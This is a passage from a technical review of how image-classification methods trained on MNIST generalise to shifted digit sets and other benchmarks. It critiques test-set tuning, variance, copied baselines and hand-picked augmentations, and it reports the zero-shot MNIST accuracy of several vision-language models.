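This breaks the rule, but it cannot have added more than 1.4 points, the difference between the best and worst rows. Choosing by MNIST accuracy would have given the same share, though only by a hundredth of a point. The team chose the range of filter sizes and the weight of the disagreement penalty in the same way.

Other digit papers are less clear about their settings:

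- *Dealing with the Evil Twins* found by grid search that its weight averaging should cover 80% of the weights, and it reports the search as accuracy on the shifted sets. The average runs from 75.1% when the method covers 20% of the weights to 78.9% at 80%.
- Li and colleagues say that they validated PDEN on MNIST's test images. Yet their figure on tuning the settings plots accuracy on the shifted sets.
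- Heidari and colleagues varied four settings of BiSDG and measured accuracy on SYNTH. All four curves peak at exactly the values used for the main results, as they would if SYNTH had decided them.

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the shifted sets would be a further breach, but none of these papers describes doing it. The random-convolutions team measured accuracy on MNIST validation images every 250 steps and kept the best network. *PEER pressure* reports the accuracy at the end of training. Released code would be firmer evidence than these descriptions because it shows which accuracy determines when the program saves a network.

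*PEER pressure* measured how much accuracy on the shifted sets varies during training and found a variance of 3.58 for PDEN on SVHN, or a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If ten checkpoints varied independently around a steady level, the best would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so picking it would add almost three points.

*PEER pressure* attributes these swings to augmentation, but its digit results support that only weakly. On SVHN, standard training has a variance of 4.76, higher than that of either PDEN or RandAugment. The table lists standard training's average variance over the four sets as 1.33, but the four entries average 2.39.

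### Can a method be chosen without the test sets?

A good substitute for the test sets in validation has to contain shifts but no test images. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) call validation on the test distribution a malpractice and create a substitute from the source images. They take all 76 edits in a standard software library, which sorts them into ten groups, and alter each validation image ten times, with one random edit from each group.

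A method that trains on the same edits would score too well on such a validation set. For those methods, they train on half of the groups and validate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. After choosing the settings, they train the final network on all the edits.

They tested this selection method on seven combinations of dataset and network, training more than 4,500 models. On average, the models it selected reached more than 98% of the accuracy of those selected on the test sets. Compared with validation on unaltered source images, it improved accuracy by a relative 15.4% when choosing between methods, but by only 1.6% when choosing a learning rate.

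Their own digit classifier trains on digits and their edge maps, and combines its predictions from both at test time. With the learning rate and the version of the method chosen automatically, it averages 82.6% on the four shifted sets. BiSDG, whose settings match the peaks on SYNTH, averages 82.7%. A method can therefore nearly match the highest published score without choosing its settings on the shifted sets, although its designers still knew what those sets look like.

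Domain adaptation has another solution, which single-source generalisation cannot borrow. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the error on the shifted set from labelled source images, giving more weight to those whose features resemble the shifted set's. The weights are a ratio of two densities:

$$w(x) = \frac{q_f(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

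Here $p_f$ and $q_f$ are the densities of the features in the source and shifted sets. Estimating $q_f$ requires unlabelled images from the shifted set, which the single-source rules forbid. The estimate also fails if the shifted set has features that never occur in the source set, because no source image can represent them.

### What gap is larger than the noise?

Two runs of the same method differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. In the random-convolutions paper, standard training averages 33.41% on SVHN over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.28 points. Suppose two methods both vary by $s$ points and each has $n$ runs. At the usual 95% level, their averages differ by more than chance would explain if the gap exceeds

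$$t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $t$ is about 2.3 for five runs each. If the spread is known and each method has one run, $t$ is 1.96.

| Runs per method | Standard deviation of each | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.28 (standard training) | 14.6 |
| 5 | 5.28 (standard training) | 7.7 |
| 5 | 2.09 (RandConv, blended) | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 (BiSDG) | 0.9 |

BiSDG's lead of 2.6 points over *AdvST* on SVHN passes this test, since both methods' results vary by less than a point, but PAR's gain of 2.7 points over standard training does not. Most tables list M-ADA and ADA without standard deviations, so readers cannot apply the test to those rows.

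Standard training's standard deviation of 5.28 points on SVHN is suspicious. The greyscale control trains on nearly the same images, because MNIST digits are already grey, but its standard deviation on SVHN is only 1.48. On MNIST, the standard deviation is 0.84 for standard training and 0.02 for the control. One poor run in five could explain both of the larger spreads. Four runs at 98.8% and one at 96.9% would produce almost exactly the reported mean and spread on MNIST, and four at 35.8% and one at 24.0% would do the same on SVHN.

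The paper does not list individual runs, so a single failed run is only an inference, but the standard deviation of the average accuracy supports it. That standard deviation would be about 2.2 points if accuracy varied independently on the four shifted sets, and 4.29 if accuracy on all four rose and fell together. The paper reports 4.23, which is consistent with one badly trained network lowering accuracy on every set.

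If so, ordinary variation is nearer 1.5 points than 5, and a gap of only about two points is enough to distinguish two methods with five runs each. PAR's apparent gain on SVHN would also disappear, because its 36.1% is practically the same as the scores of the four good runs. Publishing every run, or at least the median, would remove the doubt.

These thresholds are still too lenient for comparing the leading methods. The standard deviations include variation from random weights and image order, but not from luck in tuning. They also leave out the effect of which 10,000 training images are chosen when every run uses the first 10,000. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, weights and data splits, because a method can win by drawing better settings. A table of twelve methods contains 66 pairs, and about three would show a significant difference at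 the 95% level by chance even if all the methods were equally good.

### Did their study find that nothing beats standard training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare standard training with eight special methods on seven multi-source datasets. No method beat standard training's average by more than one point, regardless of how they chose the settings. When they chose settings using the training domains, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best method 67.2%.

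The gains on digits may still be real, because that study did not include the MNIST-10k protocol. It also ran standard training with a strong network and, except on the two MNIST variants, the usual augmentation. In the digit papers, standard training has no augmentation, while most of the successful methods consist largely of augmentation. The fair baseline for BiSDG or *AdvST* is therefore standard training with the same edits at random strengths, which neither method's results include.

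### With or without USPS?

Including USPS raises every method's average, but by different amounts. In the random-convolutions results, standard training averages 53.5% with USPS and 44.9% without it, while blended RandConv averages 72.9% and 69.4%. The gain from blended RandConv is therefore 19 points with USPS and 24 without it. Including or excluding USPS can also change how the methods rank.

| Method | Average with USPS | Average without USPS |
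|---|---|---|
| Standard training (2020 baseline) | 49.3 | 40.1 |
| d-SNE | 52.1 | 38.3 |
| L2D | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| PDEN | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| MCL | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| *AdvST* | 80.1 | 75.1 |
| Edge-map method of Efthymiadis and colleagues | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| BiSDG | 82.7 | 78.4 |

d-SNE beats standard training by almost three points when the average includes USPS, but is nearly two points worse when USPS is left out. Leaving out USPS also reverses the order of MCL and *AdvST*. The edge-map method, which classifies 98.7% of USPS images correctly, ties with BiSDG when USPS is included and trails it by about a point otherwise.

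An average with USPS and an average without it are both valid. Including USPS adds a shift in size and position that the other three sets test less directly, while leaving it out focuses the average on changes in colour and background. If a paper reports all four accuracies, readers can calculate either average.

### Different networks under the same heading

Most digit papers use a small convolutional network, but its size varies. The network in the random-convolutions paper has two convolutional layers with 64 and 128 filters, two fully connected layers of 1,024 units each, and a final layer that outputs the ten class scores.

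*Dealing with the Evil Twins* instead describes a three-layer fully connected network, while *PEER pressure*, a month older and with the same first author, describes a multi-layer convolutional one. Yet their RandAugment results are almost identical, at 57.78% and 57.76% on SVHN and 77.09% and 77.15% on MNIST-M. Two such different networks would be unlikely to match so closely, so one description may be a mistake.

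Results on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, show how much the network can matter. *AdvST* averages 64.1% with ResNet-18 in Heidari and colleagues' table, but *PEER pressure*, which uses the older AlexNet for PACS, reports 49.9% for it. Standard training scores higher with AlexNet, at 46.4% compared with 38.9% for ResNet-18, according to Efthymiadis and colleagues. The apparent gain from *AdvST* over standard training is therefore 25 points with ResNet-18 and under four with AlexNet. Part of that difference may come from different teams running the code, but a gain measured on one network doesn't automatically carry over to another.

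### Rows that pass from paper to paper

Many comparison tables mix new results with old ones. *PEER pressure*, *Dealing with the Evil Twins* and Li and colleagues' paper all repeat the 2020 figures for standard training exactly (27.83% on SVHN and 49.29% on average), and Heidari and colleagues' table gives them in rounded form. Later measurements of the average are higher, at 52.9% in Zhao and colleagues' paper and 53.5% in the random-convolutions paper. A method therefore appears to gain about four points more when it is compared with the 2020 average instead of the later ones.

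For RandAugment the differences are larger. Li and colleagues report an average of 66.4%, *Dealing with the Evil Twins* 71.8% and *PEER pressure* 74.0%. Heidari and colleagues reuse the 66.4% figure, which puts BiSDG 16 points ahead of RandAugment. With the 74.0% figure, the lead would be under nine points. The gain from weight averaging in *Dealing with the Evil Twins* would likewise fall from seven points to five with the RandAugment baseline from *PEER pressure*. Nearly all of the difference between those two papers' baselines comes from SYNTH, where *Dealing with the Evil Twins* reports 65.4% and *PEER pressure* 73.7%.

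*PEER pressure* marks the rows it took from the original papers, but the marks are incomplete, since its unmarked row for PDEN is identical to the published one on all four datasets.

Papers can also copy a result without specifying which variant of the method produced it. Efthymiadis and colleagues' table lists RandConv with an average of 74.56%, but that figure is for RandConv combined with ordinary augmentation. Blended RandConv alone scored 72.88%, and the unblended variant that Gokhale and colleagues used scored 72.02%. The name RandConv can therefore refer to any of three results, which span 2.5 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring methods.

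### Does a list of edits give the answer away?

BiSDG applies inversion and solarising to its training digits. Both edits can reverse a digit's contrast, which is part of the shift in SVHN, SYNTH and MNIST-M, so a researcher who chooses them builds that part of the shift into the training data by hand. The advantage is large, since adding reversed copies alone raised the accuracy of standard training from 49.3% to 69.4% in Tian and colleagues' results.

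Li and colleagues object to choosing edits by hand because the right type and strength depend on what the target looks like. Their table lists methods that use hand-picked edits separately from those that don't. PDEN beats M-ADA, the best rival without hand-picked edits, by 15.3 points, and RandAugment by 8.3. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out augmentation that reproduces the known difference between domains in an artificial dataset, such as training on rotated digits for Rotated MNIST. They consider it sensible to use prior knowledge on datasets from natural sources.

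By that standard, inversion would be acceptable preparation for SVHN but not for MNIST-M, whose strokes are made by inverting a photograph. The same network is tested on both, so the standard does not determine whether inversion is acceptable here.

More seriously, the AutoAugment results may depend indirectly on labelled SVHN images, because one of the method's released sets of edits was found by searching on SVHN. Li and colleagues say only that they kept the original settings and do not name the set they used. The scores don't show which set it was either, since AutoAugment is ten points below RandAugment on SVHN but five points above it on SYNTH.

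The defence of hand-made lists is that inversion is an ordinary image operation. Photo software has offered it for decades, and someone listing changes that leave a digit readable might include it without having seen SVHN. Efthymiadis and colleagues strengthen this defence by using every edit in the library, so they cannot favour those that suit a benchmark. They use the same library to train on digits, drawings and medical images. On digits, their result ties with that of BiSDG's curated list, which suggests that a high score does not require carefully selected edits.

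That argument is convincing for a whole library used without selection, but weaker for a list of twelve edits with chosen strengths, assembled after years of published results on the same four test sets. Either way, the list gives a method information that ADA and M-ADA don't use. Retraining without inversion and solarising would show how much that information helps. Heidari and colleagues' ablations remove the worst-case penalty and the standardisation step, but keep both edits.

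### What a trustworthy digit result reports

- How the team chose every setting and checkpoint, with a clear label on anything chosen by accuracy on the shifted sets.
- The accuracy of each of at least five runs, or their mean, median and standard deviation.
- All four shifted sets separately, and the average both with and without USPS.
- The exact network, the number of training images and the number of training steps.
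- Standard training and the closest rivals, run again in the same code, with a mark on every copied row.
- The full list of edits and their strengths, where it came from, and the accuracy without inversion or solarising.

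## Do gains on digits carry over to other images and other kinds of robustness?

Methods that do well on the shifted digit sets usually do well on sketches of objects too, though often by a smaller margin. The link is weaker for paintings and for damaged MNIST digits. Most of the evidence comes from four other benchmarks:

- PACS has seven kinds of object, each shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
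- DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings for testing networks trained on ImageNet's photographs.
- MNIST-C is the MNIST test set with fifteen kinds of artificial damage.

### Five methods on three benchmarks

Heidari and colleagues tested BiSDG on digits, PACS and DomainNet. For PACS and DomainNet, they trained only on photographs and tested on the other styles. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on the shifted sets for the five methods that appear in all three comparisons.

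| Method | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 54.6 | 37.8 | 24.3 |
| ME-ADA | 59.3 | 39.6 | 24.7 |
| RandAugment | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| *AdvST* | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |
| BiSDG | 82.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three, even though the digit network is small and starts from random weights, while the PACS network is a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. A method's success on digits is therefore not specific to digits or to one small network.

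Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, so three unrelated rankings would all agree about once in 14,400 times, but these rankings were probably related. ME-ADA is ADA with one extra term, and AdvST and BiSDG use many of the same edits as RandAugment. The order is also close to the order of publication. Researchers tend to publish a method when it beats earlier ones on every benchmark they report, so a method that won on digits and lost on PACS would be less likely to appear in such a table.

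The sizes of the gains vary more across benchmarks than the order of the methods does. BiSDG's accuracy is 28.1 points higher than ADA's on digits, 27.5 points higher on PACS and only 4.0 points higher on DomainNet. It makes 62% fewer errors than ADA on digits, 44% fewer on PACS and 5% fewer on DomainNet. Heidari and colleagues don't investigate the difference. PACS also trains on photographs and shows a large gain, which is evidence against the explanation that DomainNet's photographs already contain most of the variety that the edits add. The number of categories may matter more. BiSDG recognises only 7.1% of DomainNet's doodles, though that is well above the 0.3% expected from guessing.

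The comparison does not include standard training on PACS or DomainNet, so it cannot show how much any method improves on that baseline. Efthymiadis and colleagues measured 38.9% for standard training on PACS with a ResNet-18, slightly above ADA's 37.8%. The two figures come from different code, but they suggest that ADA's gain on digits may not carry over to PACS. On DomainNet, ADA is only 0.1 points ahead of CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a patch of one photograph into another.

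The table also doesn't show which of the top two methods is better on PACS. BiSDG leads AdvST by 0.6 to 1.8 points on the three styles, but the standard deviations are 1.4 to 2.0 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Its lead on DomainNet is about as small, but the standard deviations there are at most 0.4 points, so the difference is probably real.

### Digits predict sketches better than paintings

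*Dealing with the Evil Twins* compares nine methods, including standard training, on digits and PACS. The best method beats standard training by 29.6 points on digits and 12.0 on PACS. RandAugment beats ADA by 17 points on digits but trails it by 1.4 on PACS, whereas in Heidari and colleagues' table it beats ADA on both. The network is a likely reason for this difference between the papers, because the standard-training score on PACS in *Evil Twins* matches AlexNet's, not ResNet-18's.

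Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. For $n$ methods it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Applied to the nine methods, it gives the following results.

| PACS test images | Rank correlation with the digit average |
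|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.97 |
| Cartoons | 0.65 |
| Paintings | −0.12 |
| Average of the three | 0.95 |

With nine methods, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be chance, and three of the nine are versions of RandAugment. Even so, a method's rank on digits closely predicts its rank on sketches but does not predict its rank on paintings. M-ADA comes seventh on digits and first on paintings, where it scores 59.0%. Plain RandAugment scores 49.1% on paintings, five points below standard training, but beats standard training by more than 15 points on sketches. The correlation for the average is high mainly because the methods differ most on sketches.

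A plausible explanation is that a sketch of a horse has little colour or texture, so a network has to recognise it by its outline, as it must with a digit. In a painting, colour and texture still help to identify the horse, so a method that trains the network to ignore them discards useful information.

Heidari and colleagues' figures only partly fit this. On PACS, the gap between ADA and BiSDG is 39 points for sketches and 12.5 for paintings, and on DomainNet it is also largest for sketches. But their five methods rank in the same order on paintings as on digits, so the zero correlation above may be specific to AlexNet or to that set of methods.

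### RandConv on damaged digits and on objects

*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* reports results for the same methods on the shifted digits, on MNIST-C and on PACS. The PACS results come from an AlexNet trained on three styles pooled together and tested on the fourth, which is easier than single-source training. The table gives the change in average accuracy relative to standard training, in percentage points. RandConv refers to the blended version with the penalty for disagreement.

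| Method | Shifted digits | MNIST-C | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Colour jitter | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Ordinary augmentation | +3.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| PAR | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Band-pass filter | +10.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| RandConv | +19.4 | +3.4 | +3.1 |

RandConv comes first in every column, which again suggests that a large gain on digits carries over at least partly to other benchmarks. But the band-pass filter, the second-best method in the table on the shifted digits, gives no improvement on the other two benchmarks. It reduces an image to outlines, which suits a digit on a plain background, but in a photograph the background has outlines too.

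The gains on MNIST-C are probably slightly too large because, as suspected earlier, one of the five standard training runs may have gone badly. Standard training has a standard deviation of 2.1 points on MNIST-C, compared with 0.4 for the greyscale control. Measured against the greyscale control, RandConv gains 2.5 points and the band-pass filter loses 1.3.

MNIST-C also separates two parts of RandConv that the shifted sets blur together. The 1 by 1 filters, which only recolour a digit but bring most of the gain on the shifted sets, raise accuracy on MNIST-C by just half a point. Allowing filters up to 7 by 7 adds little on the shifted sets but raises MNIST-C from 88.7% to 91.2%. Larger filters smear and distort the strokes, which is presumably closer to the damage in MNIST-C than a change of colour is. Robustness to new colours and robustness to damage are thus largely separate achievements,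 even for the same ten digits and the same network. (Adversarial robustness is different again, since M-ADA led there and not RandConv.)

On PACS, RandConv's whole gain comes from sketches. Accuracy on them rises from 55.3% to 72.0%, while accuracy on photographs falls from 86.8% to 81.8%. The disagreement penalty helped slightly on digits but lowers the PACS average by 0.9 points. Without it, accuracy on photographs stays at 86.6%. Adding ordinary augmentation to RandConv also helped on digits but lowers the PACS average. Random filters therefore help on both digits and objects, but the best settings differ.

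### Sketches and renditions of ImageNet objects

The same team trained networks on ImageNet from random weights, with and without RandConv, and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 18.1% with the unblended version and to 16.9% with the blended one. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 20.2% to 28.8% with the unblended version and to 30.7% with the blended one. PAR's designers tested it on a slightly stronger AlexNet, where it raised accuracy by one percentage point. A network trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of artworks reached 17.6%, but that approach needs a collection of paintings and a second network to repaint the photographs.

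Shape bias is how often a network classifies a picture by its outline when the outline belongs to one object and the surface to another. RandConv raised AlexNet's shape bias from 25% to 48% without blending and 55% with it. The blended version has the stronger shape bias but lower accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, so shape bias is only a rough guide to how well a network recognises drawings.

RandConv did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, but it does on photographs. The table compares ResNet-18 results on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, with results on photographs of the same categories. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

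| Training | Photographs | Renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.2 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| RandConv | 83.7 | 37.4 | 46.3 |
| RandConv, blended | 72.7 | 35.8 | 37.0 |

The blended version of random convolutions narrows the gap between photographs and renditions by 18 points, but about 15 of those come from doing worse on photographs and fewer than three from doing better on renditions. The random-convolutions paper nevertheless presents the narrower gap as an improvement. This loss doesn't show up on digits because colour and texture don't help a network identify a digit, whereas they often help it identify animals or food in photographs.

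### Does a robust pretrained network pass its robustness on?

Most work on photographs takes a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the new task. The RandConv paper tested whether robustness gained during ImageNet training survives fine-tuning. It used the unblended version of RandConv in ImageNet training and the blended version in fine-tuning on PACS. The table gives average accuracy on PACS in per cent.

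| ImageNet training | PACS fine-tuning | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 66.6 | 76.0 |
| RandConv | Standard | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| Standard | RandConv | 69.6 | 79.5 |
| RandConv | RandConv | 73.0 | 82.7 |

Robust pretraining still helps after fine-tuning. It helps about as much as using RandConv in fine-tuning, and doing both gives nearly the sum of the two gains. Another pairing of the two versions raises ResNet-18's accuracy to 84.1%. As before, sketches benefit most. With standard fine-tuning, robust pretraining raises AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 69.2% but lowers its accuracy on photographs by two points.

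The result fits the earlier experiments in which a network's starting weights determined how it treated inverted digits. However, both training stages here used images of objects. The team did not fine-tune a RandConv-trained ImageNet network on MNIST, so the experiment does not show whether robustness to new textures in photographs would help with street numbers.

### Why no method wins on every shift

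The results of a much larger comparison are less consistent. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, none of which contains digits. Four show simple shapes or toys under controlled conditions, one contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and one contains wildlife photographs from camera traps.

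They describe each image by attributes such as shape, colour or hospital, then use one attribute as the label and vary another. They study three kinds of shift: the two attributes are correlated in training but not in the test, some values of the varied attribute are rare in training, or some are missing from it. No method was best in every case. Starting from ImageNet weights worked best on the simple datasets when values were missing, but not on tissue or wildlife images. Ganin and Lempitsky's adversarial method and augmentation worked best on tissue, and two network designs with no special training worked best on wildlife.

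Wiles and colleagues found clear gains over standard training, unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Most came from pretraining and augmentation, and special domain generalisation methods rarely did much better than augmentation, which agrees with the digit results. But the value of an augmentation depended on the data, as random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets and harmful on tissue images. Augmentation also did poorly when the training set was small, although on digits it works very well with only 10,000 images.

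On one dataset of coloured shapes, the results depended on which attribute the methods had to name. Every method was perfect at naming the colour of unseen shapes, but not at naming shapes in unseen colours.

Their study differs from training on MNIST alone in one important respect. If $a$ is the varied attribute and $v$ is a value missing from training, their third kind of shift requires

$$p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0,\quad p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0,\quad \big|\{u: p_{\text{train}}(a=u)>0\}\big|>1.$$

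The last condition requires the training images to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that a network has some chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter. MNIST's background has only one value, which makes the digit test harder in this respect. A method that adds the missing variation therefore has more room to improve accuracy here than on most of the shifts that Wiles and colleagues studied.

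The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Heidari and colleagues tested five methods that all alter training images, and their tests all change an object's appearance but leave its shape roughly recognisable. Wiles and colleagues compared very different methods and included tissue images, in which colour can help identify the class. A ranking of methods on digits is more likely to hold for shifts like those Heidari and colleagues tested.

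### A colour change that SVHN did not need

An augmentation can also fail to carry over because the new training set already contains the variation. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) sets out a method that learns an augmentation from examples. It takes two unmatched collections of images, such as sunny and snowy street signs, and trains a generator $G(x,\delta)$ to turn an image $x$ from the first into one that would fit in the second. The numbers in $\delta$ control details such as how much snow there is. The classifier then trains on the hardest version of each image:

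$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell\big(G(x_j,\delta),y_j;w\big)$$

Here $w$ is the classifier's weights and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed values of $\delta$. The method uses ADA's worst-case idea but searches over a learned kind of change instead of separate pixels. One version tries several random values of $\delta$ and keeps the worst, another follows the gradient, and a third simply adds randomly changed images.

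Because the generator needs no labels, it can be trained on one dataset and used on another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two such tests on digits. In one, a generator learned to turn blue backgrounds red on coloured MNIST digits and was then used to train classifiers on several similar datasets with blue backgrounds, including USPS and sets of handwritten letters and Japanese characters. These classifiers classified images with red backgrounds better than ordinary classifiers did, though on USPS the ordinary classifiers sometimes came close.

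In the other test, generators trained on MNIST-M learned to add colour to grey images and remove it from coloured ones. They worked convincingly on SVHN images, but the classifiers trained with them improved only marginally. The thesis explains that the task was easy from the start because SVHN already contains images in many colours, including some that are nearly grey.

That explanation suits a classifier trained on colour SVHN images, but it is less convincing for one trained on grey SVHN images, which have no colour variety. The small gain there more likely means that hue matters little for reading street numbers, as the greyscale control on MNIST also suggested. Neither classifier was trained on MNIST, so the test shows the limits of a colour augmentation but doesn't measure transfer from MNIST to SVHN.

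### Does the collapse survive large-scale pretraining?

The networks in the MNIST-10k protocol start from random weights, but many current image systems start from models trained on vast collections of pictures and text. There are two ways to test such a model on the digit sets. In zero-shot use, the model picks a label for each image from a list, without any training on MNIST. In fine-tuning, it trains further on MNIST and then classifies images from the shifted sets. Only fine-tuning resembles the MNIST-10k protocol, and even then the model's earlier training data may have included street numbers and printed digits.

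Two recent sources report zero-shot accuracy on MNIST itself. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 MNIST images, a hundred per digit. *MIEB* (2025), a benchmark of models that turn images into lists of numbers, also includes MNIST. The first four rows of the table come from *MYOPIA* and the last three from *MIEB*, with accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy on MNIST |
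|---|---|
| Qwen-VL Max | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision | 59.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 21.6 |
| EVA02-CLIP bigE-14 | 79.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 62.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 49.0 |

A small network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits scores over 98%, higher than all of them. The CLIP rows are mainly of historical interest. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model for matching pictures with captions, picks the label whose caption fits the image best. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

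CLIP ViT-B/32 appears twice, with scores 27 points apart. Sampling error on 1,000 images is too small to explain the difference. Both papers report 88% to 89% for this model on CIFAR-10's photographs, so a faulty copy of the model is also unlikely. The wording of the captions is a more probable cause, since there are more ways to describe a picture of a 7 than a picture of an aeroplane. The other models' zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Mesabah and colleagues added a description of each digit and of the image to the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell to 86.4% and LLaMA's to 40.2%.

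Neither set of results covers SVHN, MNIST-M or SYNTH, so they cannot show whether the collapse persists. The order of difficulty might even reverse for a model trained on images from the web, because its training data probably contains more photographed numbers than tiny white digits on black. But a high zero-shot score on SVHN would show only that the model can read street numbers, since SVHN has been public since 2011 and the model may have trained on its images or on many others like them.

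The evidence on fine-tuning is older and smaller in scale. ImageNet weights greatly improved Siry and colleagues' ResNet-18 on MNIST-M, but it still fell about 40 points short of what training on MNIST-M can achieve. Fine-tuning on MNIST could also erase some of what a pretrained model has learned, such as how to read dark digits or ignore clutter, because MNIST contains neither. This did not happen to Hosseini and colleagues' letter-trained network, but that network was far smaller than a model trained on web-scale data.
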